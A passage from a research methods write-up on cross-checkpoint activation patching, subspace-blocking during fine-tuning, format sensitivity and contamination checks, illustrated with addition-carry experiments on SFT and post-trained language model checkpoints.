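The 2026 paper *Weight Patching* distinguishes ordinary activation patching, which compares two inputs in one model, from cross-model patching, which compares two models on one input. A good writer-reader experiment needs both comparisons. A hidden state from another checkpoint can disrupt the reader just because it differs slightly from the reader's own states, so researchers have to separate this disruption from the effect of the information in the state.

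Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, built in such a control. The study compares Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after SFT with the final version, which had also gone through DPO and RL. The models solved addition problems, and Dalton tried to change the carry, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. Each checkpoint served as both writer and reader. The carry effect is

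$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(\mathbf{h}_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(\mathbf{h}_{\text{same input}})$$

where $m$ is the reader's preference, in log-probability, for the digit that would be right if the carry were reversed. The first state comes from a matching problem with the opposite carry, and the second from the writer's run on the reader's own problem. Both states cross between checkpoints in the same way, so subtracting one result from the other removes the disruption that crossing causes.

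On 64 controlled problems, patching within each checkpoint had an average effect of about zero, and it never produced the complete answer that a reversed carry should give. Fifteen pairs of naturally written solutions showed a small effect:

| Writer | Reader | Effect on the digit | Effect on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| SFT | Final | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Final | SFT | 0.21 | 0.06 |
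| Final | Final | 0.27 | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the digit by about 1.35, which is rarely enough to change the answer. The interaction was close to zero, but here that is weak evidence about what post-training changed. If a patch barely works even within one checkpoint, the researchers may not have found the state that matters, and patching between checkpoints can't show which checkpoint writes or reads it. Linear probes detected the carry better than chance in both versions, so the models did encode it.

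Dalton's other crossover used text instead of hidden states. The SFT and final checkpoints each wrote out their reasoning for 100 addition problems, then answered the problems using their own reasoning and the other's. With reasoning from the SFT checkpoint, the SFT reader got 89% right and the final reader 91%. With reasoning from the final checkpoint, they got 96% and 95%. The writer effect is 5.5 points, the reader effect is 0.5 and the interaction is −3, which is within the range of chance. The later training made the model's written reasoning more useful to both readers but did not make the model better at using reasoning it was given. This is an effect on written reasoning rather than on a task state, and the benefit was limited to these traces, since both checkpoints scored at least 98% when they answered the problems directly.

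### Blocking changes during fine-tuning

Swapping states shows what a finished model can do with a better task state. It doesn't show that fine-tuning needed to change the state to produce the gain. To test this, researchers could prevent the change during training and see what is lost on held-out tasks. A possible procedure is:

1. Find a layer and token of the base model where patching reliably brings about a task. Average the hidden states there for each task, across all formats. The directions in which these averages differ form the task subspace.
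2. Fine-tune one copy of the model as usual.
3. Fine-tune a second copy with an added penalty on movement within the task subspace.
4. Fine-tune a third copy with the same penalty on a random subspace.
5. Check that all three copies do equally well on the trained tasks, then compare them on the held-out ones.

The loss for the second copy is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \lVert P\,(\mathbf{h}(x) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}(x)) \rVert^2$$

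where $P$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the task subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the block.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model scores 30% on held-out tasks, the ordinary tuned copy 70%, the copy with the random block 66%, and the copy with the task block 48%. Blocking itself lowers the score by 4 points, and blocking the task subspace in particular lowers it by another 18. Nearly half of the 40-point gain would then depend on changing the task states, which would be strong evidence for the strengthening hypothesis. If fine-tuning instead generalises through read-out or format, the two blocked copies should score about the same.

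The random block has to cover as much of the movement that fine-tuning causes as the task block does, and matching the number of directions is not enough to ensure this. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only about 0.24% of that movement, so blocking them would have almost no effect. Researchers should choose random directions in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the states as much as it does in the task subspace, or add random directions until the totals match.

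Fine-tuning may also create a new task code outside the blocked subspace or at another token. A small loss would then be weak evidence against the strengthening hypothesis. Researchers can check for a new code by repeating the search for function vectors in the blocked copy. They could also freeze every layer up to the one where the task state forms, which would prevent new codes from forming in those layers. But Laubrock's hybrids showed that weights in the lower layers can affect the read-out, so freezing them might also block part of the read-out.

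Function-vector-guided training shows that a model can still learn its training tasks under a similar restraint.

### When format is part of the task

The grid requires changing the format while keeping the task the same, which isn't always possible. Zhao and colleagues avoided multiple choice for their logic problems because checking a proposed solution is a very different problem from finding one. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), small models solved some grid puzzles when they wrote a program but not when they produced the answer grid directly. Accuracy also fell sharply when the puzzles changed in size but kept the same rule, so a drop in accuracy in a new format may partly reflect a model's general sensitivity to change.

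Dalton's results on addition show how much format can matter. In one condition, the models had to write the digits of the sum in reverse order, and in another, vertical bars separated the digits in the question.

| Checkpoint | Usual format | Reversed answer | Bars in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.6% | 22.7% | 62.5% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Final | 85.9% | 56.9% | 56.3% |

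The final version lost much less accuracy than the SFT version when it had to reverse the answer (29 points against 59), but more when the question contained bars (30 against 19). A researcher who tested only one of these formats could conclude that the later training made addition either less or more dependent on format, depending on which one it was. The conditions used different sums, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a grid needs several new formats.

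Tuning a separate model directly on each new format also helps. If that model does badly too, the format makes the task harder. Researchers can then report the main model's improvement over the base model as a fraction of the directly tuned model's improvement.

### When pretraining already contains the new task

A task can be missing from the fine-tuning data and still be common in pretraining text. Dalton searched about 2.6 million records of public post-training data for the sums in the test, which had 98 different sums at each length. The records contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. The search did not cover the pretraining data, and it could not show whether similar sums had taught the models a general method.

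Random logic problems and made-up rewriting rules reduce this risk, but using only artificial tasks would bias the experiment against the read-out hypothesis, because a base model is unlikely to have a state for a task that no text contains. A better grid would include held-out tasks that the base model can do when given examples and others that it can't. The read-out hypothesis predicts large gains mainly on the tasks the base model can already do.

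### Disruption and the choice of layer

The same-input control deals with one kind of disruption, and other checks are available. Zhou put each model's own state back into it and confirmed that the output did not change. Rotating one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible barely changed the interaction, from 1.61 to 1.62. Laubrock checked how well his hybrid models predicted ordinary text, and repeated the swap on factual statements that the base and SFT versions judged equally well. If a hybrid fails on such a task, the swap itself has damaged the model.

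The choice of layer is harder to deal with because it partly determines the result. If the boundary between writer and reader is near the bottom of the network, the writer has done almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain will count as a reader effect, while a boundary near the top will make nearly all of it count as a writer effect. In Zhou's models, the average interaction was 1.80 logits with the boundary halfway up, 1.15 at 80% of the depth and 0.34 at the last layer. It stayed positive throughout, but no single figure describes how the gain from fine-tuning was split between writer and reader.

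Researchers should report results for every layer, or choose one in advance for a reason that doesn't depend on the tuned model. For example, they could use the layer where the base model's task vectors work best. Choosing the layer with the largest effect can produce false results unless the final test uses new data. Dalton tried 31 layer boundaries and three text lengths on 16 problems and kept the settings that worked best, but the effect on the carry disappeared when Dalton tested the main setting on 64 new problems.
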